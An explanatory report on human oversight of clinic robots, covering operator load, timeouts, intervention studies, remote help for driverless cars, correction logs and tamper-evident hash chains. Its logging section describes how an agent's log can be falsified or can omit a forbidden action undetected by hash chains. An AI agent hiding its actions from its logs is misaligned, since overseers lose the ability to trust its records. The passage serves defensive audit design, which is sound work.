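If 40 robots each make 60 decisions an hour and escalate 2% of them, operators receive 40 × 60 × 0.02 = 48 calls an hour. At 90 seconds per call, that is 72 minutes of work every hour, or the full-time work of 1.2 operators.

An average load of 1.2 operators requires at least two people. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, each of two operators is busy 60% of the time, but about 45% of calls still have to wait, and the average wait over all calls is about 51 seconds. A third operator cuts the share of calls that wait to about 14% and the average wait to about 7 seconds. A clinic that staffs for the average load will therefore often leave robots waiting for an operator.

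Calls also tend to come at the same time. If the lift breaks down and all 40 robots call at once, they create an hour of work, which takes two operators half an hour to clear. Software that grouped calls with the same cause would help, because one answer could then release many robots.

The escalation rate matters more than anything else in this calculation. At the 58% of steps at which the toy-sorting arm asked for help, the same fleet would need about 35 operators, almost one per robot. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden of handovers as

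burden = C·(L + I)

where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the length of each intervention. If switching takes 60 seconds and the correction 30, halving the number of handovers saves more than making every correction instant.

### What the robot does while it waits

Calling a person is of little use if the robot causes harm before anyone answers. When a trigger fires, the robot should cancel the rest of its action chunk and move to a safe state. An arm holding vials over a patient should probably move them away before it waits. The safety filter has to keep running during the wait, since people will walk near the robot.

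The robot should also avoid stopping where it blocks others. If it asks for help halfway through a doorway, a trolley can't get past until an operator is free. If its route leads through a narrow passage, it should resolve any uncertainty before entering.

The operator's answer may be out of date when it arrives. If an operator takes 51 seconds to reply that the robot may pass on the left, the corridor may have changed since the robot sent its image. The robot should compare the current scene with that image and ask again if they differ.

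### If nobody answers

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged home robot that watches for signs that an older person has fallen or lost consciousness. If it detects one, it stops moving, asks "Are you okay?" and starts a timer of 60, 40 or 20 seconds, depending on how serious the signs are. New signs can shorten the wait but never lengthen it. If the person doesn't answer in time, the robot sounds an alarm and alerts others.

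A stop command halts the robot's movement at any time, but it does not cancel the alert. This is sensible, because someone who wants the robot to stand still may still need help. Clearing the emergency takes two reset commands within ten seconds, so one accidental word can't do it.

The timers worked in 105 automated trials and in 25 staged trials performed by one researcher. Meng and colleagues point out that someone asleep might not hear the question. They did not measure how often the robot would raise false alarms in daily life or whether the remote alerts arrived. A robot that depends on a reply should treat a message as delivered only when a person acknowledges it.

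The clinic robot should never treat silence as permission. This rules out using the preview method described earlier for irreversible actions, because a robot using that method goes ahead unless someone objects. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI in business operations, recommends tying every monitored signal to an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for the escalation. The clinic's robot might call the pharmacist first, then the charge nurse if nobody answers within 60 seconds. After another two minutes without an answer, it would go back the way it came and wait in the store room. If the delivery is urgent, the second call should also tell the nurse to fetch the saline by hand.

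The robot needs a separate plan for lost contact, because it cannot call anyone. A timer usually triggers this plan. If the operator's station sends a signal every 0.1 seconds and the robot reacts after three missed signals, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres before it starts to respond. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop when it loses contact, but stopping inside a lift could trap the robot and block the lift. A better plan might let the robot leave the lift slowly under its onboard safety filter, if the rules for that machine allow it, and then wait. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands queued during the gap and resend its question with a new image.

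## Whether human overrides come in time and improve the outcome

Stops, takeovers and calls for help all depend on a person noticing a problem, acting in time and choosing a better action than the robot would have. Even a pinned correction requires someone to notice a mistake first. Engineers know far more about how quickly brakes work than about how well people perform these tasks.

### A time budget

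Suppose the clinic robot is travelling at 1 metre per second when a nurse, watching by camera, sees it heading for the stairs. The nurse takes 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, the robot travels

d = 1 × (1.5 + 0.2) + 1²/(2 × 2) = 1.95 metres

The robot stops in 0.35 metres if an onboard sensor applies the same brakes after 0.1 seconds. If the software finishes a one-second action chunk before responding to the nurse, the robot travels up to another metre, for a total of up to 2.95 metres.

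These figures are only illustrative, but the nurse's reaction time accounts for most of the distance. A perfect wireless link would shorten it by 20 centimetres, whereas slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second would cut the total from 1.95 metres to 0.53. The totals hold only if the nurse is already looking at the right screen. If the nurse is helping a patient and looks up ten seconds later, the robot will have travelled another 10 metres at its original speed.

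### When people step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, model the decision to step in as a comparison between what a person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in) = Φ(Q_own − Q_expected − c)

Here Q_own is the value of the person's intended action, Q_expected is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so a result of 0 gives 50%.

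Suppose c is 1 and the nurse thinks their own action is worth 2 more than the robot's. The nurse then intervenes with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the nurse has to find a headset first, and c rises to 3, the probability falls to 16%. The formula uses the action the nurse expects from the robot rather than its actual next action, so the probability is also 16% with c at 1 if the nurse wrongly expects the robot to turn off at the lift and therefore thinks the two actions are equally good.

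The stakes also affect whether people intervene. In an example from USC, where the model originated, a robot moves quickly toward a glass on a countertop, and people are more likely to step in if the glass is full of water than if it is empty.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions, and better than assuming that nobody would ever intervene. But it assumes that people understand the robot accurately, and these participants had some idea of what to expect because they had just watched three of its attempts. The model also ignores everything before the present moment.

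It also treats the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot's action was good enough. That is reasonable when someone is watching closely and can take over easily, but in the clinic, the nurse may not have intervened because they were in another room.

The robot's recent progress seems to influence when people intervene. For *Q-OIL*, eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning. The quality of the robot's immediate action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in, but progress had often stalled or reversed in the period before they did. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a rule based on single poor actions. Still, fewer than one in five of the stalled-progress rule's predictions were right, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

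According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they were instructed to do so, that would partly explain the result. The two findings are also compatible, since watching a robot get stuck probably makes a person expect less of it afterwards.

A stall is a poor cue for safety interventions. A robot carrying saline to the ward can make steady progress while heading toward the stairs, so someone who reacts mainly to stalls could step in late or not at all.

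### Whether the correction is an improvement

As noted earlier, *Q-OIL* reports that the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. To compare the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with a function Q*(s, a) that estimates how soon the task would succeed if the robot took action a in situation s and then followed the reference policy. They counted a correction as better if it had a higher Q* than the robot's own action at the same moment. If human and robot actions were equally good, each would be better about half the time, so the low end of the range is barely above chance.

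Success n steps away has a value proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, so the researchers could convert values into steps. On average, a corrective action implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the reference policy's action. For people's ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. People may do worse when they take over because they start from an awkward position they did not choose.

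The researchers scored whole takeovers in a similar way:

progress = (steps left before − steps left after) ÷ length of the takeover

A 20-step takeover that reduces the remaining distance from 60 steps to 50 scores 0.5, half an expert's pace. In the study, the pace of 83.0% of takeovers was slower than an expert's, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning they left the robot further from its goal.

These numbers have limitations. If the reference policy grasps a can from the right, a person who goes for the left may score badly even though both grasps would work. The participants also had only two camera views and a simplified controller. The numbers concern only steering, so they weaken the case for takeovers much more than the case for stops.

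A clumsy correction can still be useful for training. The *Q-OIL* method gives the policy a bonus for trying what people did, without requiring it to copy them exactly. On a real two-armed robot, the trained policy put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined copying with practice never completed the full task, although people controlled the robot for 25% of its training steps, compared with 18% for *Q-OIL*.

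### What constant watching costs

In *Trial without Error*, the 2017 game-playing experiment mentioned earlier, a person watched the agent for about four hours before a trained filter took over the job. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their approach would not scale to harder settings because it would need too much human labour.

Training a filter to recognise a dangerous movement takes a long time when the movement is rare. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 movements, and the filter needs 100 examples to recognise it. Someone has to watch about a million movements to collect the examples for that one hazard, which takes about 28 hours at a tenth of a second each. If a better policy makes the same mistake a tenth as often, collecting them takes about 280 hours. The person also has less to do as the robot improves, which is unlikely to help them react within 1.5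 seconds.

### Evidence from driverless cars

The best field evidence on remote help comes from driverless cars and trucks, which typically rely on "a small army of human overseers" (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about these workers to seven companies. The table combines the replies from Aurora (2026) and the other six with follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). The delay in the table is the one-way signal time and excludes the time a person needs to think.

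| Company | One-way delay | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Advise |
| May Mobility | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s | Suggest or approve manoeuvres |
| Motional | 0.30 s to staff, 0.08 s back | Suggest or approve paths |
| Nuro | 0.20 s | Give limited advice |
| Tesla | Not given | Advise or change the path; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 0.15 s within the US, 0.25 s from abroad | Advise |
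| Zoox | At worst 0.33 s | Advise |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* compares the speed of its link to the blink of an eye, but a person's answer takes longer. Waymo's reply to Markey gives the average time from a car's request to that answer as "a matter of seconds" and does not give a worst case. Waymo adds that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, and that it does not design these requests for avoiding collisions.

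Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Over a week, they work 11,760 hours for 400,000 paid trips, which is less than two minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. Today's learned robot policies would probably create a much heavier load for operators. But all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't tell.

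Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies reported in their replies whether staff answer more slowly or less accurately toward the end of a shift.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes the clearest case of wrong help. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote agent on whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so remote staff were not the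 only ones to make this error.

The car had correctly stopped, and the human's answer made the outcome worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard is weakest in the situations where it matters most, because a car that could reliably identify an active school bus would have less need to ask for advice. Markey's office questions whether the agent held a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The investigation continues, but the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake.

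The clinic robot could fail in the same way. If it asks whether an unlabelled carton is dry and a hurried pharmacist taps "yes", it may carry saline past the stairs. For questions like this, the robot could also check the order record and stay where it is if the record contradicts the pharmacist's answer.

A collision in Santa Monica illustrates how remote staff can be too slow to brake in an emergency. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked before it hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If a remote person had taken 1.5 seconds to react, with a delay of 0.15 seconds each way, the car would have travelled nearly 14 metres before the brakes came on.

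There is less evidence about late help. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not handle the lack of traffic lights. Slow answers from remote staff could make such a blockage worse, but the article does not establish that they did.

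Only part of this carries over to robots in buildings. Remote staff mostly answer questions or suggest a path, and the vehicle can reject their suggestions, so their record is evidence about advice and provides little evidence about binding stops or takeovers. A robot with a tray jammed in its gripper may need someone to steer its arm, which takes longer than answering yes or no. The robot's slower speed helps, because at 1 metre per second it covers less than a seventh of the distance the Santa Monica car would have covered in the same time.

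The companies' caution about takeovers seems the most useful lesson. Tesla allows staff to start driving a car remotely only when it is stationary or barely moving. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph but had never used it outside training. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its call. A clinic could likewise have the robot reach a safe state by itself before a remote person begins to steer.

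### Showing the operator what comes next

PHIL ("proactive human-in-the-loop"), the preview method from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, is one way to compensate for slow reactions. In the operator's headset, two coloured trails show where the gripper's tips will go, and the gap between the trails shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. The operator holds a trigger to take over and releases it to return control.

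The preview gives little warning. Each plan covers 30 movements at 20 per second, or 1.5 seconds, but the policy replaces it after 10 movements, so only the first half second is fairly certain to happen. A preview like this would be too short for the clinic robot in the time budget, which needs 2.2 seconds to stop after the nurse sees a problem, including half a second of braking. A map of the planned route would give a mobile robot's operator much more time.

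PHIL also uses the plans for training. While the operator steers, the policy keeps producing plans that the robot does not execute. The software pairs each rejected plan A⁻ with the movements the robot executed instead, A⁺, and trains the policy to minimise

L = L_demos − λ·log σ(β·[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here ℓ measures how poorly the policy fits a sequence of movements, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the policy comes to fit the correction better than the rejected plan. L_demos keeps the policy close to its original demonstrations. λ sets the weight of the comparison, and β sets its sharpness.

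The researchers tested PHIL on four tasks with a real arm, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five corrected episodes per condition. Average success was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger without previews for one type of policy, and 76.9% and 57.8% for another. The two methods differ in both the preview and the training method, so a further experiment separated these effects. The table gives average success over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

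| How operators gave corrections | Policy copies the corrections | Policy learns to prefer them to rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with a preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference on average with ordinary copying, and towel folding got slightly worse, but it helped a lot with PHIL's own training method. Oddly, copying a mixture of both kinds of correction worked almost as well as the full method, while the same mixture ruined PHIL's training. Each result rests on only five corrected episodes, so one unusually good or bad episode could change it a lot.

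The preview's clearest benefit was a reduction in unnecessary recovery movements. Over 120 successful runs, policies trained by imitation made 214 of these movements when their corrections were collected without previews, and 21 when they were collected with previews. An operator who steps in before an error does not have to demonstrate how to recover from it, so the policy is less likely to repeat that recovery when nothing is wrong.

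The PHIL study measured how well the retrained policies performed, not whether operators stepped in sooner or prevented more errors. It is good evidence that previews can improve training data, but whether a preview helps a nurse stop a robot in time remains untested.

### Two measures of an override

Yang and colleagues include latency and fail-safe recovery in their list of what the governance of physical AI has to cover. Two working measures would let a buyer check both. The first is

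override success = overrides that reach the intended safe result in time ÷ all overrides attempted

An override attempt counts as soon as the operator gives the command, even if the command never reaches the robot. It succeeds only if the robot does as commanded, reaches a safe state within a set time and causes no new harm in the process. Suppose clinic staff try to stop a robot 40 times. Two commands get lost, two stops cause the robot to drop a tray, and in one case the robot stops too late. The override success rate is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, although 95% of the commands reached the robot.

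A takeover should also leave things better than the robot would have left them. Engineers can estimate whether it does by restarting a simulator from the moment of takeover many times, with and without the operator's actions, and comparing the results.

The second measure is

time to safe state = moment the robot reaches a safe state − moment the operator gives the command

This time excludes the operator's reaction, which depends on the person and the workplace. The clinic robot takes 0.7 seconds, or up to 1.7 if it first finishes a one-second chunk. A humanoid's time includes kneeling. A maker should report the slowest results as well as the average. If 95 of 100 stops take 0.7 seconds and five take 3 seconds because the link drops, the average is only about 0.8 seconds, but the robot travels an extra 2.3 metres in each of those five.

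Both measures omit mistakes that nobody noticed, as do the disengagement reports that some regulators collect on automated cars. A clinic could estimate how often mistakes go unnoticed by staging harmless errors at unannounced times, such as sending the robot toward the stairs with an empty saline bottle while a technician stands by to stop it. If staff on normal duty respond to 12 of 20 staged errors, and 90% of their overrides succeed, they prevent about 54% of such errors.

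## What a record of a correction must contain

A clinic can calculate its override success rate only if it has a record of every attempt, including when the nurse gave the command and when the robot reached a safe state. An investigator may need the same records to reconstruct an accident, and an engineer may need them to remove one person's corrections from the policy. It is therefore best to start from the questions people will ask and choose the fields needed to answer them.

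### From questions to fields

Suppose the clinic robot sets off with a box of gloves and a bottle of saline that someone added without listing it in the order record. The staircase pin is in force, but it doesn't block the route because its matcher reads the order record. A nurse sees the robot approaching the landing and takes over. A complete record of this takeover might contain the following.

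| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which robot and task? | Robot 3, delivery 5512 to the east ward, order lists gloves only |
| Who acted? | Charge nurse, staff code N-14, signed in on tablet 2 |
| With what authority? | Permission to stop and steer ground-floor robots, issued by the clinic's access system, valid until 15:00 |
| Which software was running? | Policy version 41, pin list version 9, safety filter version 6 |
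| What did the robot sense? | Stairs 3.9 metres away; link to a camera image that was 80 milliseconds old |
| What did the policy propose? | 25 movements of 2 centimetres each, toward the landing |
| What did the operator command? | Full takeover: brake, then turn toward the lift |
| What did the robot execute? | The first 10 proposed movements, a controlled stop over 25 centimetres, then the nurse's steering |
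| What triggered the override? | The nurse's own decision, with the reason "saline in the tray"; no monitor raised an alarm, and the staircase pin found no liquid |
| When? | Command at 09:14:07.3, robot stationary 0.7 seconds later |
| What happened next? | Robot stopped 3.45 metres from the stairs; nurse steered it to the lift; delivery arrived at 09:19; nothing fell; outcome "assisted" |
| Did the policy change? | Yes: third of seven sessions in that night's training, 200 training steps, random seed 8815; the resulting version 42 began running two days later |

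Nobody can fill in the last row at 09:14, so the software should add it later as a new record linked to the original, which should stay unchanged.

This record points to a gap in the order system. If it had contained only "nurse took over near stairs", an engineer would probably have blamed the policy or rewritten the pin, and the next unlisted bottle would have taken the same route. If a rule layer like Qin and colleagues' started the override, the trigger field should also identify the rule.

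The authority field is easy to get wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example from office software. A firm states that a person approves every external email, and its email agent has logged a confirmation under an employee's account. But the separate server that issues permissions has no record of permission for that email. Zhao concludes that the confirmation shows only that something happened in the agent's interface. The clinic's access system, not the robot, should therefore issue and log the nurse's permission. Even then, the record can't establish what the nurse understood or rule out that a colleague had borrowed the tablet.

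The software field should name the version that was running, which may not be the newest. Gao and colleagues point out that releasing a newly trained policy does not by itself activate it on a robot. In a shorter paper on physical AI, they also recommend recording message delays, the age of the data, and changes in lighting, friction and human activity. For example, a wet floor could explain why a correct stop ended too close to the stairs.

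### Why the proposal and the executed action need separate fields

When the policy's 10 centimetres left and the nurse's 10 centimetres right cancel out in an even blend, a log of only the executed action looks the same as if both had wanted to go straight. With the proposal and the operator's share α also on record, an engineer can recover the nurse's command:

a_operator = (a − (1 − α)·a_robot) / α

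With left as negative, this gives (0 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 10 centimetres to the right. Storing the command directly is still safer, because a safety filter may have changed the blend before it reached the motors.

Leaving the robot's proposal out of the log can also shift blame onto the operator. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators are blamed for errors they only partly controlled. If the blended motion hits a trolley and the log shows only that the nurse was holding the joystick, the nurse will look responsible for a movement that matched neither the nurse's command nor the robot's proposal.

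Recording the robot's action and the human's in separate fields also makes it possible to judge the corrections. *Q-OIL* could determine how often the human's action was better only because it had logged both.

### Why a task finished after help counts as assisted

Suppose the clinic robot attempts 100 deliveries and completes 90. The nurse takes over in 30 of the 100, each time for a tenth of the journey, and 25 of those 30 are completed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* gives formulas for two common measures. The intervention rate is the average share of time steps with an active intervention, which is 3% here. The success rate under intervention counts every completed task, including the 25 in which the nurse took over, so it is 90%.

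The robot finished only 65 deliveries without help, but a buyer who saw only those two figures might think it nearly always manages alone. Its true unaided success rate could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, since some of the 30 takeovers may have been unnecessary. The log should therefore mark each task as unassisted, assisted or failed, and the clinic should measure unaided performance in separate trials. *AutoIntervene* reports such trials, generally with 25 unassisted runs on real robots for each task and method. Gao and colleagues add that testers should decide what human help is allowed before testing starts. Otherwise someone can decide afterwards that a small push didn't count.

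### Removing one person's corrections

An engineer may need to undo what one person taught a robot, for example because a nurse who taught it for months leaves and withdraws consent for the use of their data, or because a porter's corrections turn out to be harmful. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studied whether a log allows the engineer to do this.

They aim to produce the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. A clinic can't build that robot for comparison, because the other staff would have to repeat weeks of corrections on a robot that behaved differently. Pathak and Krishna could build it because they used simulated robots and scripted users, which are programs with fixed preferences.

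In one task, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the other, a three-joint arm lifts an object over a block onto a shelf. The users disagreed about which gap to use or which way the elbow should point, where to put the object, and how fast to move. Three users took turns, each completing four sessions of ten attempts. After every session, the policy trained for 200 steps. Half of each training batch came from that session's corrections, a quarter from the replay buffer of earlier corrections, and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

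Pathak and Krishna compared two policies by measuring how differently they act in the same situations. Training is partly random, so two runs with the same users produce slightly different policies. They call the typical size of that difference the *noise floor*, and a removal method that gets within one noise floor of the target is as good as anyone can expect.

Two main methods were tested. *One-pass retraining* deletes the person's corrections, mixes everyone else's together and trains once from the original policy. *Replay* returns to the policy saved just before the person's first session, then repeats the other users' sessions in their original order with the same random seeds.

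When users corrected the robot by taking over, replay ended 0.91 noise floors from the target on the delivery task and 0.90 on the arm. One-pass retraining ended 1.30 floors away on the delivery task. The two scales differ slightly because the floor for replay leaves out randomness from before the person arrived. The policy from which nobody had been removed was only 1.0 to 1.75 floors away, so 1.30 should not be read as close.

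Retraining missed the target mainly because the order of the sessions was lost. The last sessions to be trained on have the strongest effect, and replaying the same sessions in shuffled order moved the delivery robot another 0.44 floors from the target. It mattered less that the other users had been correcting a robot already shaped by the removed person. Pathak and Krishna tested this by having every user correct the original robot, before it had been trained on any corrections. Retraining was still just as far off on the delivery task, at 1.30, and its error on the arm fell by only 26%.

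This result concerns robots that train after each session. One-pass retraining may work better for methods such as RECAP, which start afresh in each round and so depend less on the order of training, but Pathak and Krishna did not test this.

### Why nudges are harder to remove

A recorded nudge contains part of the robot's own action, and therefore part of what earlier users taught it. Suppose a porter has taught the robot to steer 10 centimetres left at some point where it would otherwise go straight. The nurse wants it to go 10 centimetres right and nudges with α = 0.3. The log stores

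0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4

or 4 centimetres left. Without the porter, the same nudge would have produced 3 centimetres right. Deleting the porter's data leaves the nurse's record in place, and that record now trains the robot to go left.

If an engineer tries to repair the record by adding the nurse's logged change, 6 centimetres to the right, to the action of the policy being replayed, the result is 6 centimetres right when it should be 3. The nurse had pushed harder because the robot was steering the wrong way. In the study, this repair did worse than plain replay at every strength of nudge.

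No method that Pathak and Krishna tested recovered the target robot for nudges between 20% and 60%. At α = 0.3, replay ended 1.50 floors from the target on the delivery task and 1.69 on the arm. Even rebuilding the corrections from each user's true intentions, which no clinic could know, barely reduced the distance. The removed person had also changed which situations the others encountered, and a log can't contain corrections for situations that never arose. This is a reason to prefer takeovers where staff may later ask for removal. Every record should at least include α.

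Two shortcuts for removing one person's corrections lowered the robot arm's success rate. Training the arm's policy to fit those corrections less closely cut the rate from 76% to 54%. Giving each user a separate add-on network and then deleting one network cut it to 2%, because the networks had learned to work together.

### Old corrections in the replay buffer

A clinic might stop accepting corrections from a harmful user and let everyone else keep training the robot. Pathak and Krishna tried this on the delivery task, where the harmful user preferred one gap and all the remaining users preferred the other. The table gives the share of trips through the harmful user's gap, minus the same share for a robot that had never met that user.

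| Further rounds of training | Old corrections stay in the buffer | Old corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.66 | +0.66 |
| 2 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| 4 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| 8 | +0.10 | +0.01 |

The habit persisted because the software kept drawing the old corrections from the buffer. When the remaining users disagreed with each other about the gap, the habit faded completely either way. The record of a correction should therefore list every place that holds a copy of the correction, so that an engineer can delete every copy.

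The log was much less useful for finding out who had taught the robot a behaviour. With one clearly harmful user among three, replaying the log without each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85 to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, the ranking produced by replay agreed only weakly with the true one. For takeovers the correlation was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Counting each user's relevant corrections gave 0.24 and needs no training, while replay took about 18,000 training steps. Part of the weak agreement may come from noise in the "true" ranking, which rests on a single rerun per user. Even so, a manager shouldn't use such a ranking to decide which nurse taught the robot a bad behaviour.

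The study's scripted users were perfectly consistent, but real staff change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges. The policies were small networks that received positions instead of camera images, and the differences between them were close to the noise. Nobody has shown that replay works on a policy the size of π0.5, or that such a policy keeps no hidden traces of a removed person. The study does show that a list of names and corrections is not enough; the log also needs the order of the updates, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Saved copies of the policy are optional because an engineer can replay everything from the original.

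### Detecting changes to the log

These uses assume that nobody has altered the log. A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. In a *hash chain*, each record's fingerprint also covers the one before:

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(record 3, h₂)

The example below uses invented two-character fingerprints; real ones are usually 64 characters long. Suppose someone edits record 2 to hide the takeover.

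| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot leaves the store room | 4a | 4a |
| 2. Nurse takes over near the stairs | 9c | 31 |
| 3. Delivery arrives | e7 | 58 |

If the editor leaves the hash 9c in place, it no longer matches the text of record 2. If they replace it with 31, record 3 no longer matches its own hash, e7, which was computed over 9c. They can recompute e7 too, which makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of e7 elsewhere can then prove that the history changed.

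Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, tested a chain of this kind on logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid. Li changed, deleted, swapped or duplicated a record in each log, and the software detected all 412 alterations. A plain log without such checks detected none. This is unsurprising, since chains exist to catch these changes. The chain increased the log's size by only 1.7%. Speed was a bigger problem. Writing 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds because the program rechecked the whole chain before each addition. A robot that makes 50 movements a second would have to add records in batches or use a writer that doesn't recheck everything.

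Deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *CATP* (2026), a design for logging software agents, demonstrates this with 600 records and outside copies of the fingerprint at records 200 and 400. Cutting the log to 550 records went undetected. Cutting it to 350 also passed the local check, but anyone holding the copy from record 400 could tell that records were missing. If the clinic sent its latest fingerprint to an outside party after every override, only the newest record could be deleted without detection.

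### Events that never entered the log

A hash chain also can't reveal an event nobody recorded, or show that a record was true when someone wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the program that runs a software agent falsify its own log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28. Omissions also happen without tampering. One widely used program, run unmodified, failed to record some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

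Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the log in both directions with a second one, kept by a separate system, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Zhao proves that something like this is necessary. If two histories differ only in one forbidden action that the agent left out of its log, the logs and their fingerprints are identical, so no method that relies on them alone can tell the histories apart.

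On the clinic robot, the nurse's tablet could log every command it sends, and the motor controller could log every command it receives. If the tablet has 41 stops and the robot's main log has 40, either the network lost one or the software failed to record it. Without this comparison, the success rate would omit failed overrides like the missing stop. The two logs have to come from separate computers, because a fault in a shared computer could corrupt both.

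An intact log also does not mean that the corrections in it were good. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) chains both a learned policy's decisions and its training updates, and cautions that valid chains support no claim about the policy's quality.

### The ethical black box

Before most of this work, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal status. Winfield and colleagues later explained the name by saying it would be unethical not to have one.

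In a fictional accident used to illustrate a robot's black box, an older woman falls at home and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The box contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators conclude that repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors. To explain why a robot did nothing, a log must also cover the periods between overrides.

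Winfield, van Maris and colleagues wrote a specification for a robot data recorder after building model recorders for two small robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Their specification, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The recorder stores the robot's clock time as well as its own, in case they differ, and can store a reason for each decision.

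The draft would not record enough about operator overrides. It logs them as text commands such as "Halt", with no standard field for who gave the command, what the policy had proposed or which policy version was running. It records a motor's target position and the position it reached, but the target position may already include the operator's change. By default, the box samples the motors every 2 seconds, in which time the clinic robot could travel 2 metres and finish several action chunks. Its checksum is non-cryptographic, so it guards against accidental damage rather than deliberate editing. In the draft's example, a "Run" command has the same timestamp as a "Halt" eight records earlier, presumably by mistake, which software could catch by rejecting timestamps that go backwards.

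Manufacturers can fill these gaps by defining extra fields, which the draft allows. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) already describes a black box that records the behaviour of the system and the operator.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton, and then a fall in which the wearer dropped a box. Two other volunteers investigated without knowing the script. Every recorded reading dropped to zero at the moment of the fall, so the investigators identified a power failure with high confidence. They couldn't establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The data showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of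 the log. A record should therefore distinguish a reading of zero from a missing one, and the recorder should alert someone to missing readings while the sensor can still be fixed.

An engineer may need the record of a correction for as long as the correction influences the policy, so a black-box recorder that overwrites its own data can't serve as the correction log. The clinic could keep a permanent log alongside the recorder and copy into it the 30 seconds of data around each override.

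### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

The fields that make a record useful also make it intrusive. Each record identifies a member of staff, and the camera image may show a patient who never touched the robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed how to keep a black box's data private as an open research question. Staff may also avoid overriding a robot if they expect managers to use the log against them. Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals. A clinic could adopt the same rule for its correction log.

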